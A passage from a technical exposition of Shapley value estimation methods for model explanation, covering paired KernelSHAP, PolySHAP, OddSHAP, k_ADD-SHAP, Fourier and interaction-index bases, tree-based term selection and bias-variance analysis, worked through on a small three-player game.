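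That example probably overstates KernelSHAP's weakness. Five players form only 15 distinct intermediate pairs, and 100 draws would usually include them all, so most of the error comes from counting some pairs more often than others. Sampling without replacement would avoid this error. In a ten-player example, Mayer and Wüthrich found that one ordering of the players and its reverse gave a more precise estimate than a single pair of coalitions, but required ten times as many evaluations. With the same number of evaluations, paired KernelSHAP was more precise.

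In the PolySHAP paper, Fumagalli and colleagues then proved that, for every game, paired KernelSHAP and paired second-order PolySHAP return the same Shapley estimates on the same sample. Mayer and Wüthrich's exactness result follows as a special case, because a second-order polynomial perfectly fits a game with only pairwise interactions. In their experiments, the error curves of the two methods coincided, and so did those of orders 3 and 4. They conjectured that, under pairing, orders k and k+1 give the same estimates for every odd k. Their proof for k = 1 relied on an explicit formula for converting second-order coefficients into first-order ones, and they had no such formula for higher orders.

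In the OddSHAP paper, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues proved the conjecture by splitting the regression into odd and even parts. Their proof uses the Fourier basis, but a short calculation with unanimity functions also works. The unanimity function u_T is the product of the 0/1 variables x_i over the members of T. On the complement, it becomes the product of the factors 1 − x_i, which expands to (−1)^|T|·u_T plus terms for smaller sets. If |T| is even, subtracting the second product from the first cancels u_T, so the odd part of u_T has order at most |T| − 1.

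So moving from order 3 to order 4 adds nothing new to the odd part of the polynomial. With ten players, it adds 210 columns to the regression but changes none of the Shapley estimates. Moving from order 2 to order 3 matters because the odd part of u_123 contains u_123 itself.

The theorem covers full frontiers, and the calculation extends it to some partial ones. The regression splits if the frontier includes, for each of its sets, every subset of two or more players. Adding a set with an even number of players to such a frontier doesn't change the paired estimates if its smaller subsets are already there. For example, adding half of all pairs to a linear fit still gives KernelSHAP's estimates. The regression doesn't split if the frontier contains {1,2,3} but not its three pairs, because the complement of u_123 includes pair terms that the polynomial lacks.

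### How many evaluations each fit needs

Although the two fits give the same estimates, KernelSHAP needs far fewer evaluations. A paired linear fit has d−1 free coefficients and one equation per pair, so it needs at least d−1 pairs, or 2d evaluations including ∅ and D. With pairing, d+1 evaluations don't determine all the coefficients, although Fumagalli and colleagues say that d+1 are enough for KernelSHAP.

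The equivalence theorem assumes that the second-order regression matrix has full column rank, so that the regression coefficients are unique. The even part has one free coefficient for each pair of players, and each pair of coalitions gives one equation for these coefficients. The fit therefore needs at least C(d, 2) distinct pairs of coalitions, or d(d−1) + 2 evaluations in total.

| Players | Minimum evaluations, paired KernelSHAP | Columns at order 2 | Minimum evaluations for a unique paired order-2 fit |
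|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 10 | 20 | 55 | 92 |
| 30 | 60 | 465 | 872 |
| 101 | 202 | 5,151 | 10,102 |

In the running example, two pairs are enough to make KernelSHAP's solution unique, but a unique second-order fit requires all eight coalitions. With 30 players, the second-order fit needs more than 14 times as many evaluations as KernelSHAP.

The rank assumption is stronger than the result requires. On a smaller sample, many second-order polynomials may fit equally well, but they differ only in their even parts. If KernelSHAP's solution is unique, they all give the same Shapley values as KernelSHAP. The OddSHAP paper's version of the theorem allows for these multiple solutions.

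Pairing also means that a third-order fit needs more coalitions than its column count suggests. With ten players, a third-order polynomial has 175 columns, and 129 of its free coefficients belong to the odd part. Determining the Shapley estimates therefore requires at least 129 pairs, or 258 intermediate coalitions.

### When pairing increases the error

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues warn that pairing doesn't always improve accuracy. It removes the noise from the even part, but the sample then contains less information about the odd part. A budget of m evaluations gives m/2 equations for the odd part, whereas an unpaired sample can provide up to m different ones.

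Mayer and Wüthrich derive variance formulas for KernelSHAP and show that pairing never increases the variance in large samples. However, they compare n pairs with n single draws, so the paired version uses twice as many evaluations. With equal numbers of evaluations, their formulas give an unpaired variance proportional to an average of e_odd² + e_even², where e is the error of the exact linear fit. Pairing changes this to the same average of 2e_odd², so in large samples it helps when e_even² is larger on average than e_odd². In the running game, the squared errors are 118 for the even part and 6 for the odd part, so pairing reduces the variance by a factor of about ten.

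Pairing increases the error in the earlier game with values 1, −1 and 0. The linear fit to that game has only odd errors, which are the same as those in the running game. KernelSHAP has a squared error of 6 with two pairs, but only 0.24 with four coalitions that don't form two pairs, because such a sample always includes at least one coalition from each of the three pairs. In the running game, these odd errors contribute only 0.24 to the average unpaired error of 22.3, so pairing removes much more error than it adds.

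Li and colleagues give an exact condition for the unbiased estimators in their *Adalina* framework. In our notation, pairing lowers the mean squared error at a fixed budget if and only if

d·K·E[ν(S)ν(Sᶜ)] + Σ (φ_i − ν(D)/d)² > 0,

where K is a positive constant that depends on the sampling rule. The expectation is over random coalitions, with probabilities that also depend on the rule. For the running game, the condition holds and pairing reduces the error by about a third. For a purely odd game, pairing exactly doubles the error, unless that error is already zero. For a purely even one, it removes all of it.

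The condition holds for any non-zero game that never changes sign, such as one based on a classifier's raw probabilities. In Li and colleagues' experiments, pairing sometimes increased the error for games with both positive and negative values. Much of pairing's benefit for a positive game can come from cancelling a constant, which subtracting the average value also does. After this subtraction, the condition depends on the covariance between ν(S) and ν(Sᶜ) instead of their expected product. For a linear game, the two values always add up to ν(D), so the covariance is negative and pairing doubles any error in the unbiased estimate. KernelSHAP avoids this because it fits a linear game exactly.

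On real models, pairing has usually helped. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues tested OddSHAP, which selects important interactions and fits only odd terms, with and without pairing. They used eight games with 14 to 101 players and budgets of 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 evaluations. Paired sampling was more accurate at every budget. The least accurate combination was unpaired sampling with only odd terms, which neither fits the even part nor cancels it.

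Including even terms in the paired version made the estimates slightly less accurate, because the number of terms was fixed and the even terms left room for fewer odd interactions. If the odd terms had stayed the same, adding even terms would have left the estimates unchanged and only increased the running time.

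## Replacing the unanimity basis: Fourier and interaction-index bases

PolySHAP builds its polynomial from the unanimity functions u_T, but we can write the same polynomial in other bases, with different coefficients. If a fit includes every term up to order k and the sample determines all the coefficients, the unanimity, Fourier and interaction-index bases give identical Shapley estimates. The choice of basis matters when a method keeps only some terms, penalises large coefficients, or has too little data to determine them all. It matters most for OddSHAP, which keeps a selection of terms that only some bases can isolate.

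### The Fourier basis

The Fourier function of a set T is χ_T(S) = (−1)^|S∩T|. It equals 1 if the coalition S contains an even number of T's members and −1 if it contains an odd number. For a single player i, χ_i is 1 when the player is absent and −1 when it is present, which is 1 − 2x_i in terms of the 0/1 variable x_i. The function of a larger set is the product of its members' functions.

To convert a unanimity function, we replace each x_i with (1 − χ_i)/2. For players 1 and 2, this gives

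u_12 = (1 − χ_1 − χ_2 + χ_12)/4.

Expanding u_T in the Fourier basis produces only terms indexed by subsets of T, and so does expanding χ_T in unanimity functions. Both bases therefore span the same polynomials of order k or less. The same holds for terms indexed by any collection of sets that includes all subsets of its members.

Least squares finds the function closest to the sampled values, subject to constraints that fix its values on ∅ and D. Neither the objective nor the constraints depend on the basis we write the function in, so both bases give the same fit.

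Let a_S be the unanimity coefficients of a game and β_T its Fourier coefficients. The conversion is

β_T = (−1)^|T| Σ a_S / 2^|S|,

where the sum runs over every set S that contains T. In the running game, β_1 = −(1/2 + 4/4 + 6/8) = −2.25. The table gives the other coefficients, along with those of the linear and second-order fits to all coalitions.

| Set | Exact game | Linear fit | Order-2 fit |
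|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 3.25 | 6.5 | 3.25 |
| {1} | −2.25 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| {2} | −2.75 | −3 | −3 |
| {3} | −0.75 | −1 | −1 |
| {1,2} | 1.75 | – | 1.75 |
| {1,3} | 0.75 | – | 0.75 |
| {2,3} | 0.75 | – | 0.75 |
| {1,2,3} | −0.75 | – | – |

Player 1's unanimity coefficient was 5 in the linear fit and 0 in the second-order fit, but its Fourier coefficient is −2.5 in both. The single-player functions are odd and the pair functions are even. Odd and even functions are orthogonal under the Shapley kernel, so adding pairs does not change the single-player coefficients. Adding χ_123, which is also odd, does change them, because two odd functions are generally not orthogonal under this kernel.

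### Shapley values from Fourier coefficients

The function χ_T equals 1 on the empty coalition and (−1)^|T| on D. Between the two it falls by 2 if T has an odd number of members, and it ends where it started if T has an even number. As with a unanimity function, the members of T share this change equally. Each gets −2/|T| when |T| is odd and nothing when it is even. Adding up the terms gives

φ_i = −2 Σ β_T / |T|,

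where the sum runs over the odd-sized sets T that contain i.

For the running game, this formula gives the familiar values:

- φ_1 = −2(−2.25 − 0.75/3) = 5
- φ_2 = −2(−2.75 − 0.75/3) = 6
- φ_3 = −2(−0.75 − 0.75/3) = 2

Using only the single-player coefficients, −2β_i, gives the Banzhaf values (4.5, 5.5, 1.5). *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal et al., 2025) lists conversion formulas for ten such indices, including the Möbius coefficients and the Faith-Shap interactions, so all ten can be computed from one Fourier surrogate.

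### k_ADD-SHAP and the interaction-index basis

A third basis uses the Shapley interaction index, which extends the Shapley value to groups. For two players, it measures how much more they add together than separately, averaged over coalitions of the other players with equal total weight for each size. In terms of the unanimity coefficients, the index of a set S is

I(S) = Σ a_T / (|T| − |S| + 1),

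where the sum runs over the sets T that contain S. For a single player, this is the formula for the Shapley value. In the running game, the indices are 5, 6 and 2 for the players, 7, 3 and 3 for the pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3}, and 6 for all three players together.

The functions that these coefficients multiply look less natural than the others. A player's function is 1/2 when the player is present and −1/2 when it is absent. A pair's function is 1/6 if both or neither are present, and −1/3 if exactly one is. For a set of three, the function takes the values 0, 1/6, −1/6 and 0 as the number of members present goes from zero to three. Every function for two or more players has Shapley values of zero, so the fitted coefficients of the single players are the Shapley value estimates, without any conversion.

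*A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (Pelegrina, Duarte and Grabisch, 2022) introduced the method as k_ADD-SHAP. They kept the indices of sets with up to k players and fitted them by least squares, with a weight of a million on ∅ and D and equal weights on all other coalitions. They noted that this might not give the exact Shapley values even when every coalition is evaluated.

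The problem already appears in the four-player game u_123, where the fourth player has no effect. With k = 2 and equal weights on all 16 coalitions, the first three players get 0.3125 each and the fourth gets 0.0625. The correct values are 1/3 each and 0.

In *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games*, Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier (2025) replaced the equal weights with the Shapley kernel. They proved that the full regression then returns the exact Shapley values for k = 1, 2 and 3, and conjectured the same for larger k. Fumagalli and colleagues proved it for every k in the PolySHAP paper by changing the basis. The interaction index of a set S depends only on the unanimity coefficients of sets that contain S, and the same holds in reverse. So if one kind of coefficient is zero for all sets larger than k, the other is too. The two methods therefore fit the same polynomials,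 apart from a constant, and PolySHAP's projection argument applies to both.

The 2025 version evaluates every coalition of the two smallest and two largest sizes, samples other coalitions in proportion to the Shapley kernel, and then weights them by the kernel again. This double weighting is a drawback on small samples, and it performed poorly in Olsen and Jullum's experiments with KernelSHAP. The 2022 version's equal weights avoid it on small samples but fail at full budget. Neither problem comes from the basis, and the corrected weights described for KernelSHAP should help with both.

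### The extra intercept

The 2025 version also has a free intercept, because its constraint fixes only the difference between the surrogate's values on D and ∅, while PolySHAP fixes both values. The intercept is a constant, and so an even function. It therefore doesn't affect the Shapley estimates from the full regression or from a paired sample, but it can change them considerably on an unpaired sample.

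On the earlier sample of {1}, {2}, {3} and {1,2}, KernelSHAP returned (3.8, 4.8, 4.4). The same linear fit with a free intercept returns (4.4, 5.4, 3.1), which is much closer to the exact Shapley values (5, 6, 2). Its surrogate equals −3.2 on the empty coalition and 9.8 on D, instead of 0 and 13. Over all fifteen samples of four coalitions, the free intercept reduces the mean squared error from 19.0 to 3.8.

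The gain comes from the even part of the game. A linear function that matches both ∅ and D has an even part of 6.5 on every coalition, while the game's even part is 1.5 on two of the three pairs and 3.5 on the third. With a free intercept, the fit's even part can move to the average of the game's values. This lowers the squared even errors from 118 to 5.3 in the full regression, so paired sampling would have almost nothing to remove. The squared odd errors are slightly larger, at 6.

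Fumagalli and colleagues recommend PolySHAP over k_ADD-SHAP, partly because the intercept adds a variable to the regression. In the running game, the extra variable is well worth having when sampling is unpaired. It would only add noise in a game whose even part is already close to ν(D)/2.

### When the basis changes the estimate

Suppose we fit a second-order polynomial to the same four coalitions, with its values on ∅ and D fixed. In the unanimity basis, this gives five equations for six coefficients. The equations determine a_1 = 1, a_2 = 2, a_3 = 0 and a_12 = 4, but only the sum of the other two, a_13 + a_23 = 6, so any split of the 6 fits the data perfectly. Least-squares software commonly returns the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, and this solution depends on the basis.

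| Basis with the smallest coefficients | a_13 | a_23 | Shapley estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 3 | 3 | (4.5, 5.5, 3) |
| Fourier | 3.5 | 2.5 | (4.75, 5.25, 3) |
| Interaction index | 3.2 | 2.8 | (4.6, 5.4, 3) |

A very small penalty on squared coefficients would produce nearly the same three answers. With a larger penalty, the basis also affects fits that have enough data.

The lasso depends on the basis even more, because it favours functions with few non-zero coefficients. The running game has four non-zero unanimity coefficients and eight non-zero Fourier coefficients, so the unanimity basis suits it better. The Fourier basis is better for the four-player game in which a coalition is worth 1 if it has an odd number of members and 0 otherwise. That game is (1 − χ_1234)/2, so it has only two non-zero Fourier coefficients, while all 15 of its unanimity coefficients are non-zero.

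Keeping only some of the terms has a similar effect. Suppose we add a single term for {1,2,3} to the linear fit of the running game. If we fit to every coalition, both u_123 and χ_123 give the exact Shapley values, because the projection argument requires only the constant and the single-player terms. But the squared residuals add up to 6.4 with u_123 and 118 with χ_123. The Fourier version fits the odd part of the game perfectly but captures almost none of the even part.

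The two choices can behave quite differently on a sample. For the pairs {1}, {2,3} and {2}, {1,3}, KernelSHAP gives (6, 7, 0). Adding u_123 changes the estimate to (4.3, 5.3, 3.3), which is closer to the truth. Adding χ_123 leaves the answer undetermined, because the odd part then has three free coefficients and the two pairs provide only two equations. The unanimity term works better here because the game contains 6u_123 and no other three-way term.

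Rounding errors are a smaller concern. Unanimity columns overlap heavily, so small errors in the data can become larger errors in the coefficients. The matrix's condition number bounds this magnification. With ten players, all 1,024 terms and equal weights, it is about 15,000 for the unanimity basis and 1 for the Fourier basis. Double-precision arithmetic carries about 16 digits, so losing four of them does little harm. If the sample barely distinguishes two functions, changing the basis does not add the missing information.

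A more practical advantage of the Fourier basis is that it separates odd terms from even ones. We can remove the irrelevant even part of a polynomial by deleting the columns for all even-sized sets except ∅. This doesn't work in the unanimity basis, because each unanimity function has both an odd and an even part. With ten players, a fourth-order fit has 385 unanimity columns, but only 130 odd Fourier columns. On a paired sample, the odd part also needs only one row per pair. Together, these savings reduce the regression's arithmetic by about 94% without changing the Shapley estimates.

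The interaction-index functions separate in the same way, with odd functions for odd-sized sets and even functions for even-sized ones. An odd-only regression could use them too and would give the Shapley values without a conversion step. But software can extract Fourier coefficients directly from decision trees, which helps to decide which terms to keep.

### Choosing Fourier terms with decision trees

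Even without the even terms, there are 4,060 sets of three among 30 players and 142,506 sets of five. A method that wants to include high-order interactions must select a few of them. ProxySPEX does this by fitting decision trees to the sampled values and looking for large coefficients in the trees. Butler and colleagues designed it to explain large language models, where the players may be the several hundred words of a prompt. It has four steps:

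1. Draw coalitions uniformly at random and evaluate the model with all other words masked.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees, a sum of decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the previous ones.
3. Compute the Fourier coefficients of the trees and keep the largest.
4. Optionally, re-estimate the selected coefficients by regression on the original data, if cross-validation favours it.

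The third step is exact and doesn't require any further model runs. A leaf of a tree is a constant. If a tree splits on player i, let L be its subtree for coalitions without i and R its subtree for coalitions with i. The whole tree is then

(L + R)/2 + χ_i·(L − R)/2.

Applying this from the leaves upwards gives all the coefficients. For example, if a tree returns 4 when players 1 and 2 are both present and 0 otherwise, the split on player 2 gives 2 − 2χ_2. Combining this with 0 at the split on player 1 gives 1 − χ_1 − χ_2 + χ_12, which is 4u_12 in the Fourier basis. A tree with at most ten splits on any path can have nonzero coefficients only for sets of at most ten players. An ensemble's coefficients are the sums of its trees' coefficients.

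Trees can find a high-order interaction without testing every set of that size, provided that lower-order interactions among the same players are also present. At each step, a tree chooses the split that reduces the error most. In a game such as u_1 + u_12 + u_123, splitting on player 1 already reduces the error, and later splits find the other terms. With the parity function χ_123, splitting on any one player leaves the same average on both sides, so no first split reduces the error. In simulations, Butler and colleagues confirmed that boosted trees do poorly on functions with a few high-order interactions and no lower-order ones among the same players.

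A test of whether real models have the helpful structure used 20 inputs from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. SPEX, an older algorithm that needs more computation, built Fourier surrogates that explained more than 90% of the variation in the model's output. Players were then removed one at a time from each of the largest terms to check whether the smaller set was also among the largest terms. On average, it was in more than 80% of cases. The running game also has this property. Its four largest coefficients belong to ∅, {2}, {1} and {1,2}, and removing a player from any of these sets gives another set in the list.

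About 200 Fourier coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full tree ensemble on both tasks. The film reviews in the sentiment task had 256 to 512 words, and 256 words already form 32,640 pairs, so a tiny fraction of the possible terms captures nearly everything the trees learned. This result is weaker evidence about the models themselves, since the trees may have missed many small interactions. SPEX also looks for sparse solutions, although its surrogates did have to predict the model well. In the OddSHAP paper, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues describe vision and language models as having a long tail of smaller terms, which suggests that sparsity is a better approximation for some games than for others.

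A surrogate can also predict a game well and still give poor Shapley values. In the running game, the terms for {1}, {2} and {1,2} account for 87% of the variation between coalitions. If we keep only these and the constant, the Shapley formula gives (4.5, 5.5, 0). These values sum to 10 units instead of 13, and player 3 gets nothing.

The usual measure of fit weights all coalitions equally, which makes such errors harder to detect when there are many players. With 100 players, about 96% of coalitions have between 40 and 60 members, but Shapley values give those sizes only about a fifth of the total weight. A surrogate that is accurate on typical random coalitions may therefore be wrong on the small and large ones that carry much of the weight in the Shapley value.

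### OddSHAP

OddSHAP uses the trees to select terms but estimates the coefficients with a constrained regression. Its main setting, η, is the number of evaluations per regression column and defaults to 10.

1. Draw m coalitions in complementary pairs, with all sizes equally likely, and evaluate the game on them.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the values.
3. If m is less than ηd, return the Shapley values of the trees and stop. TreeSHAP, an algorithm for tree models, computes these exactly.
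4. Otherwise, extract the trees' Fourier coefficients and select the m/η − d odd-sized interactions with the largest absolute values, rounding m/η up.
5. For each pair, compute the odd part of the game, which is the target of the regression.
6. Fit the single-player terms and the selected interactions to these targets by weighted least squares, subject to the efficiency constraint.
7. Convert the coefficients into Shapley values with the Fourier formula.

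The constraint in step 6 requires the fit to match ν(∅) = 0 and ν(D). Since the constant is the only even term, it must equal ν(D)/2, and the odd coefficients must add up to −ν(D)/2. As in LeverageSHAP, the software imposes this exactly by projection.

We can carry out the regression by hand for the running game. The odd targets for {1}, {2} and {3} are −0.5, 0.5 and −3.5. If we include the term for {1,2,3}, the equations are

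−β_1 + β_2 + β_3 − β_123 = −0.5

β_1 − β_2 + β_3 − β_123 = 0.5

β_1 + β_2 − β_3 − β_123 = −3.5

β_1 + β_2 + β_3 + β_123 = −6.5.

Adding the last equation to each of the others gives β_2 + β_3 = −3.5, β_1 + β_3 = −3 and β_1 + β_2 = −5. The solution is β_1 = −2.25, β_2 = −2.75 and β_3 = −0.75 for the players, and −0.75 for the interaction. These are the same odd coefficients as in the exact game. The constant is 6.5 instead of the correct 3.25, but this doesn't affect the Shapley values.

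With 30 players and 10,000 evaluations, OddSHAP fits 1,000 columns, 30 for single players and 970 for interactions. A full third-order fit would include all 4,060 sets of three players and no sets of five, while OddSHAP can include some of each, depending on which interactions the trees find. The 10,000 evaluations form 5,000 pairs, so the regression has five equations per column rather than ten. At η = 2 it would have one equation per column and no surplus data.

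Selecting terms by the absolute size of their coefficients seems sensible, even though the Shapley formula divides each coefficient by |T|. An omitted term adds noise to the regression in proportion to how much it varies between coalitions, which depends on the coefficient before that division.

The regression makes OddSHAP less dependent on the trees than ProxySPEX is. If the trees select useless interactions, OddSHAP wastes columns and its estimates become noisier, but the regression is still consistent, as in PolySHAP, because the fit always includes the single-player terms. The trees need enough depth to find the interactions. In tests by Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, trees limited to fewer than five levels made the estimates less accurate, and trees deeper than the default of ten improved them little.

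The number of columns grows with the budget, which makes the regression slow to solve at large budgets. Solving it takes on the order of (m/η)²·m/2 operations, so doubling m multiplies the work by eight. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues recommend capping the number of interactions when the budget is large.

The fallback in step 3 is a precaution, since with 30 players it applies below 300 evaluations even though a paired linear fit needs only 60. Below 300, any errors in the trees carry over to the estimates. At exactly 300, the regression has room for only the 30 single-player terms, so OddSHAP reduces to LeverageSHAP with paired sampling. Every ten evaluations beyond that allow one more interaction term.

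With fewer than six players, the default threshold exceeds the number of coalitions. The running game has eight coalitions and a threshold of 30, so OddSHAP would return the trees' Shapley values even after evaluating all eight. The original Shapley formula is the better choice for such small games.

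## How polynomial order changes bias and variance

In ordinary curve fitting, raising the order of a polynomial tends to reduce bias but increase variance. A straight line fitted to curved data is biased because it misses the curve in the same way however many points we collect. A high-order polynomial can follow the curve, but it has high variance because its coefficients change a lot from one sample to the next. We might naturally expect the same for Shapley values, with KernelSHAP's linear fit giving biased estimates and higher orders removing the bias but adding variance.

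Leaving out interactions does not bias the Shapley values when we fit to all coalitions with the Shapley kernel. In the running game, the fits of order 1, 2 and 3 all return the exact values (5, 6, 2), even though the linear fit misses every intermediate coalition by between 2 and 6 units. The missing interactions cause errors only when we fit to a sample, and there they mainly add variance. A higher order therefore reduces variance at first, but raises it again once the polynomial has nearly as many coefficients as the sample has equations.

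### The leading error

*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) splits the error of a Shapley estimator into a leading term, which is a plain average over the draws, and a remainder that shrinks faster as the sample grows. The result covers weighted least squares with any set of columns, so it applies to every polynomial order.

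Let h be the polynomial that we would get by fitting to all coalitions, and let ν − h be its error. For each player i, define

g_i(S) = d·1[i ∈ S] − |S|,

where 1[i ∈ S] is 1 if S contains player i and 0 otherwise. With m independent draws S_1, …, S_m, the leading error of player i's estimate is

(1/m) Σ_j [w(S_j)/p(S_j)] · g_i(S_j) · (ν(S_j) − h(S_j)),

where w is the Shapley kernel in Musco and Witter's scaling and p(S) is the probability of drawing S. Each draw contributes the polynomial's error on that coalition, times a multiplier. These contributions average to zero over all possible draws, so the leading error has no bias. Its mean square, added up over the players, is V/m, where V is the variance of one draw's contribution.

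At order 1, V is the same quantity that appeared in Chen and colleagues' guarantee for KernelSHAP and LeverageSHAP. If the rule draws all coalition sizes equally often, it simplifies to

V = d(d−1)·R',

where R' is the weighted squared error of h over all coalitions. For the running game, V is 124 at order 1, 6 at order 2 and 0 at order 3. In a large sample of independent draws, the second-order fit should therefore have about a twentieth of the linear fit's mean squared error.

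Adding columns cannot increase R', because setting the new coefficients to zero gives the same fit as the smaller polynomial. So when all coalition sizes are equally likely to be sampled, a higher order never makes the leading error worse. This is not guaranteed under KernelSHAP's sampling rule, because V then weights the errors differently from the regression that produced h.

### Why the multiplier is the same at every order

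The leading error depends on the polynomial order only through h. The multiplier stays the same, even though a regression with 465 columns solves a very different linear system from one with 30. A short derivation shows why.

Let ⟨f, g⟩ be the sum of w(S)f(S)g(S) over all coalitions S between ∅ and D, and let ⟨f, g⟩_m be its estimate, the average of [w(S)/p(S)]·f(S)g(S) over the m draws. Let ĥ be the polynomial fitted to the sample, and let δ = ĥ − h be its difference from the full fit h.

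1. In the Shapley formula, ν(S) has the coefficient w(s)(d−s) if S contains i and −w(s)s if it doesn't. Both cases equal w(s)·g_i(S). So for any function f that is zero on ∅ and D, player i's Shapley value is ⟨f, g_i⟩.
2. Both ĥ and h match the game on ∅ and D, so δ is zero there. Since h has the exact Shapley values, the error of the estimate is ⟨δ, g_i⟩.
3. The function g_i is itself linear, with coefficient d−1 for player i and −1 for everybody else, and it is zero on ∅ and D. Any fit with a column for every player can therefore move in the direction of g_i. Least squares stops only when no such move helps, which means that ⟨ν − ĥ, g_i⟩_m = 0, or equivalently ⟨δ, g_i⟩_m = ⟨ν − h, g_i⟩_m.
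4. Adding and subtracting this quantity gives

φ̂_i − φ_i = ⟨ν − h, g_i⟩_m + (⟨δ, g_i⟩ − ⟨δ, g_i⟩_m).

This identity is exact. The first term on the right is the leading error, and the bracket is the remainder. The weights that turn a game into a Shapley value already lie in the linear space, so extra columns do not change the multiplier and affect the leading error only by shrinking ν − h.

The remainder is the gap between a sum over all coalitions and its sampled estimate, applied to a small function. With a fixed number of columns, δ and the sampling gap each shrink like 1/√m, so the remainder shrinks like 1/m. Any bias in the estimate must come from the remainder. This is consistent with the negligible bias that Covert and Lee measured for KernelSHAP.

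Paired KernelSHAP is equivalent to paired second-order PolySHAP, but its leading error term differs from that of an unpaired second-order fit. At a fixed budget, pairing doubles the weight of the odd errors, whereas the unpaired second-order fit removes even errors by modelling them and leaves the odd errors at their original weight. In the running game, the leading error is 12/m for paired KernelSHAP and 6/m for the unpaired second-order fit. Fumagalli and colleagues compared the two on real models, and on three of their games (a sentiment classifier, house prices and breast cancer) paired KernelSHAP's error was 1.9 times as large as the unpaired fit's. On games with 60 or more players, paired KernelSHAP had the lower error because the pair terms used up too much of the second-order fit's budget.

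### When the remainder takes over

The leading term predicts the mean squared error well only if the remainder is small, and in the running game the prediction is poor. The table compares the predicted error with the actual one, averaged over the six possible samples that contain five of the game's six intermediate coalitions. The prediction accounts for sampling without replacement.

| Fit | Free coefficients | Predicted by the leading term | Actual |
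|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | 2 | 4.96 | 7.75 |
| Order 2 | 5 | 0.24 | 6 |

The leading term accounts for most of the error in the linear fit, but for only 1/25 of the squared error in the second-order fit, which has no surplus data. For example, when the sample omits {3}, the leading term gives second-order errors of 0.2, 0.2 and −0.4 for the three players, while the actual errors are 1, 1 and −2.

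Liu and colleagues bound the remainder using the largest value of ℓ(S)/p(S), the ratio of a coalition's leverage score to its sampling probability. The bound on the mean squared remainder grows with the square of this maximum and falls with m². If the game's values are bounded and V is of order d, the bound implies that the leading term is accurate once m is of order d log⁴ d for KernelSHAP and d log² d for LeverageSHAP. The proof assumes independent draws and a small ridge penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared coefficients to the objective so that the fit always has a unique solution.

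They don't work out the bound for higher orders, but we can see how it would scale. The ratio ℓ(S)/p(S) averages to the number of free coefficients, so its maximum is at least d' − 1. Up to logarithms and constants, the required budget grows like d'²/V. If V were still of order d, then for 30 players d'²/d would be 30 at order 1, about 7,200 at order 2 and about 680,000 at order 3. V also falls as the order rises, which increases the required budget further. The breast cancer results below show that real fits do much better than this, so the bound is probably very loose for polynomials.

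A rule of thumb from ordinary regression is more useful in practice. If the regressors were independent and normally distributed, fitting d' coefficients to m equations would multiply the leading variance by roughly

m/(m − d').

The factor is 1.25 when the number of columns d' is a fifth of the number of equations m, 2 when it is half, and grows without bound as d' approaches m. PolySHAP's columns are overlapping products of 0/1 variables and its samples contain no repeats, so there is no proof that the rule holds here, but it does predict where the trouble should start. With paired sampling, m is the number of pairs of coalitions and d' is the number of odd columns.

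### What the leverage bound charges for

The leverage guarantee penalizes extra terms more than the leading error does, because the budget it requires grows with d'. For large budgets, it bounds PolySHAP's squared error by a multiple of d·d'·R'/m, while the leading error is d(d−1)·R'/m. Ignoring constants and the permitted failure probability, the bound is larger by a factor of about d'/d.

The bound is larger because it limits the error in all d' coefficients of the polynomial. The Shapley values depend on only d−1 independent combinations of those coefficients, and errors in the rest cancel out. The earlier threshold of 94% for 30 players came from this difference. Judging by the leading term, removing any of the missed variation helps if the budget is large enough for the remainder to be small.

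Neither result fully describes the error at realistic budgets. The leading term ignores the error from estimating extra coefficients, while the leverage bound includes the full penalty for all of them however large the sample is. The rule of thumb lies between the two. It implies that the extra columns increase the error by about 11% at m = 10d', so a higher order would offset that increase by removing about a tenth of the missed variation.

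### Where real bias enters

The argument so far depends on an unpenalised least-squares fit, a fixed set of columns that includes one for every player, and enough data to determine the estimates. Methods that drop any of these conditions can be biased enough to matter.

Bias is clearest when a method returns a surrogate's Shapley values without adjustment. Some methods fit decision trees to the sampled values and return the trees' Shapley values, while ProxySPEX computes Shapley values from only the trees' largest Fourier terms. Neither surrogate has to satisfy the orthogonality condition in step 3 of the derivation, so its fitting error can bias the estimate, even at full budget.

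Penalties have a similar effect. Suppose we fit the linear function to all six intermediate coalitions of the running game and add the sum of squared deviations from an equal split to the objective. The estimates move a third of the way towards the equal split of 13/3 each, giving about (4.8, 5.4, 2.8) instead of (5, 6, 2). This bias fades with more draws if the penalty stays fixed while the sum of squared errors grows, as in Liu and colleagues' analysis, but remains if the penalty grows in proportion to the number of draws. The lasso selection in the SHAP library goes further and deletes players' columns.

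When the sample is too small to determine the coefficients, the solver usually returns the smallest ones that fit, which also pulls the estimates towards an equal split. With a single coalition from the running game, a linear fit has one equation for two free coefficients. If we sample {1}, the fit sets φ_1 = 1 and splits the remaining 12 equally between the other two players. The average of the six possible estimates is about (4.7, 5.2, 3.2), exactly halfway between the equal split and the true values.

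OddSHAP uses the same sample to select interactions and to estimate their coefficients, which can bias its estimates. The leading error averages to zero for a fixed set of terms, but it may not when the terms depend on the sample, because the selection favours interactions that happen to look large in that sample. OddSHAP is still consistent, but the size of the bias below full budget is unknown because Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues report only the total squared error. Selecting terms on one half of the sample and fitting them on the other would remove this source of bias but halve the number of equations available for the fit.

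### Correcting a surrogate with its residuals

RegressionMSR shows how to use a flexible surrogate without inheriting its bias. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, start from the fact that Shapley values are additive. For any surrogate f,

φ_i(ν) = φ_i(f) + φ_i(ν − f).

If f is a tree ensemble or a linear function, a fast algorithm computes the first part exactly. The second part, the Shapley value of the surrogate's errors, is estimated by averaging over the sampled coalitions. Each sampled coalition S contributes its error, ν(S) − f(S), multiplied by the coefficient of ν(S) in the Shapley formula and divided by the probability of drawing S.

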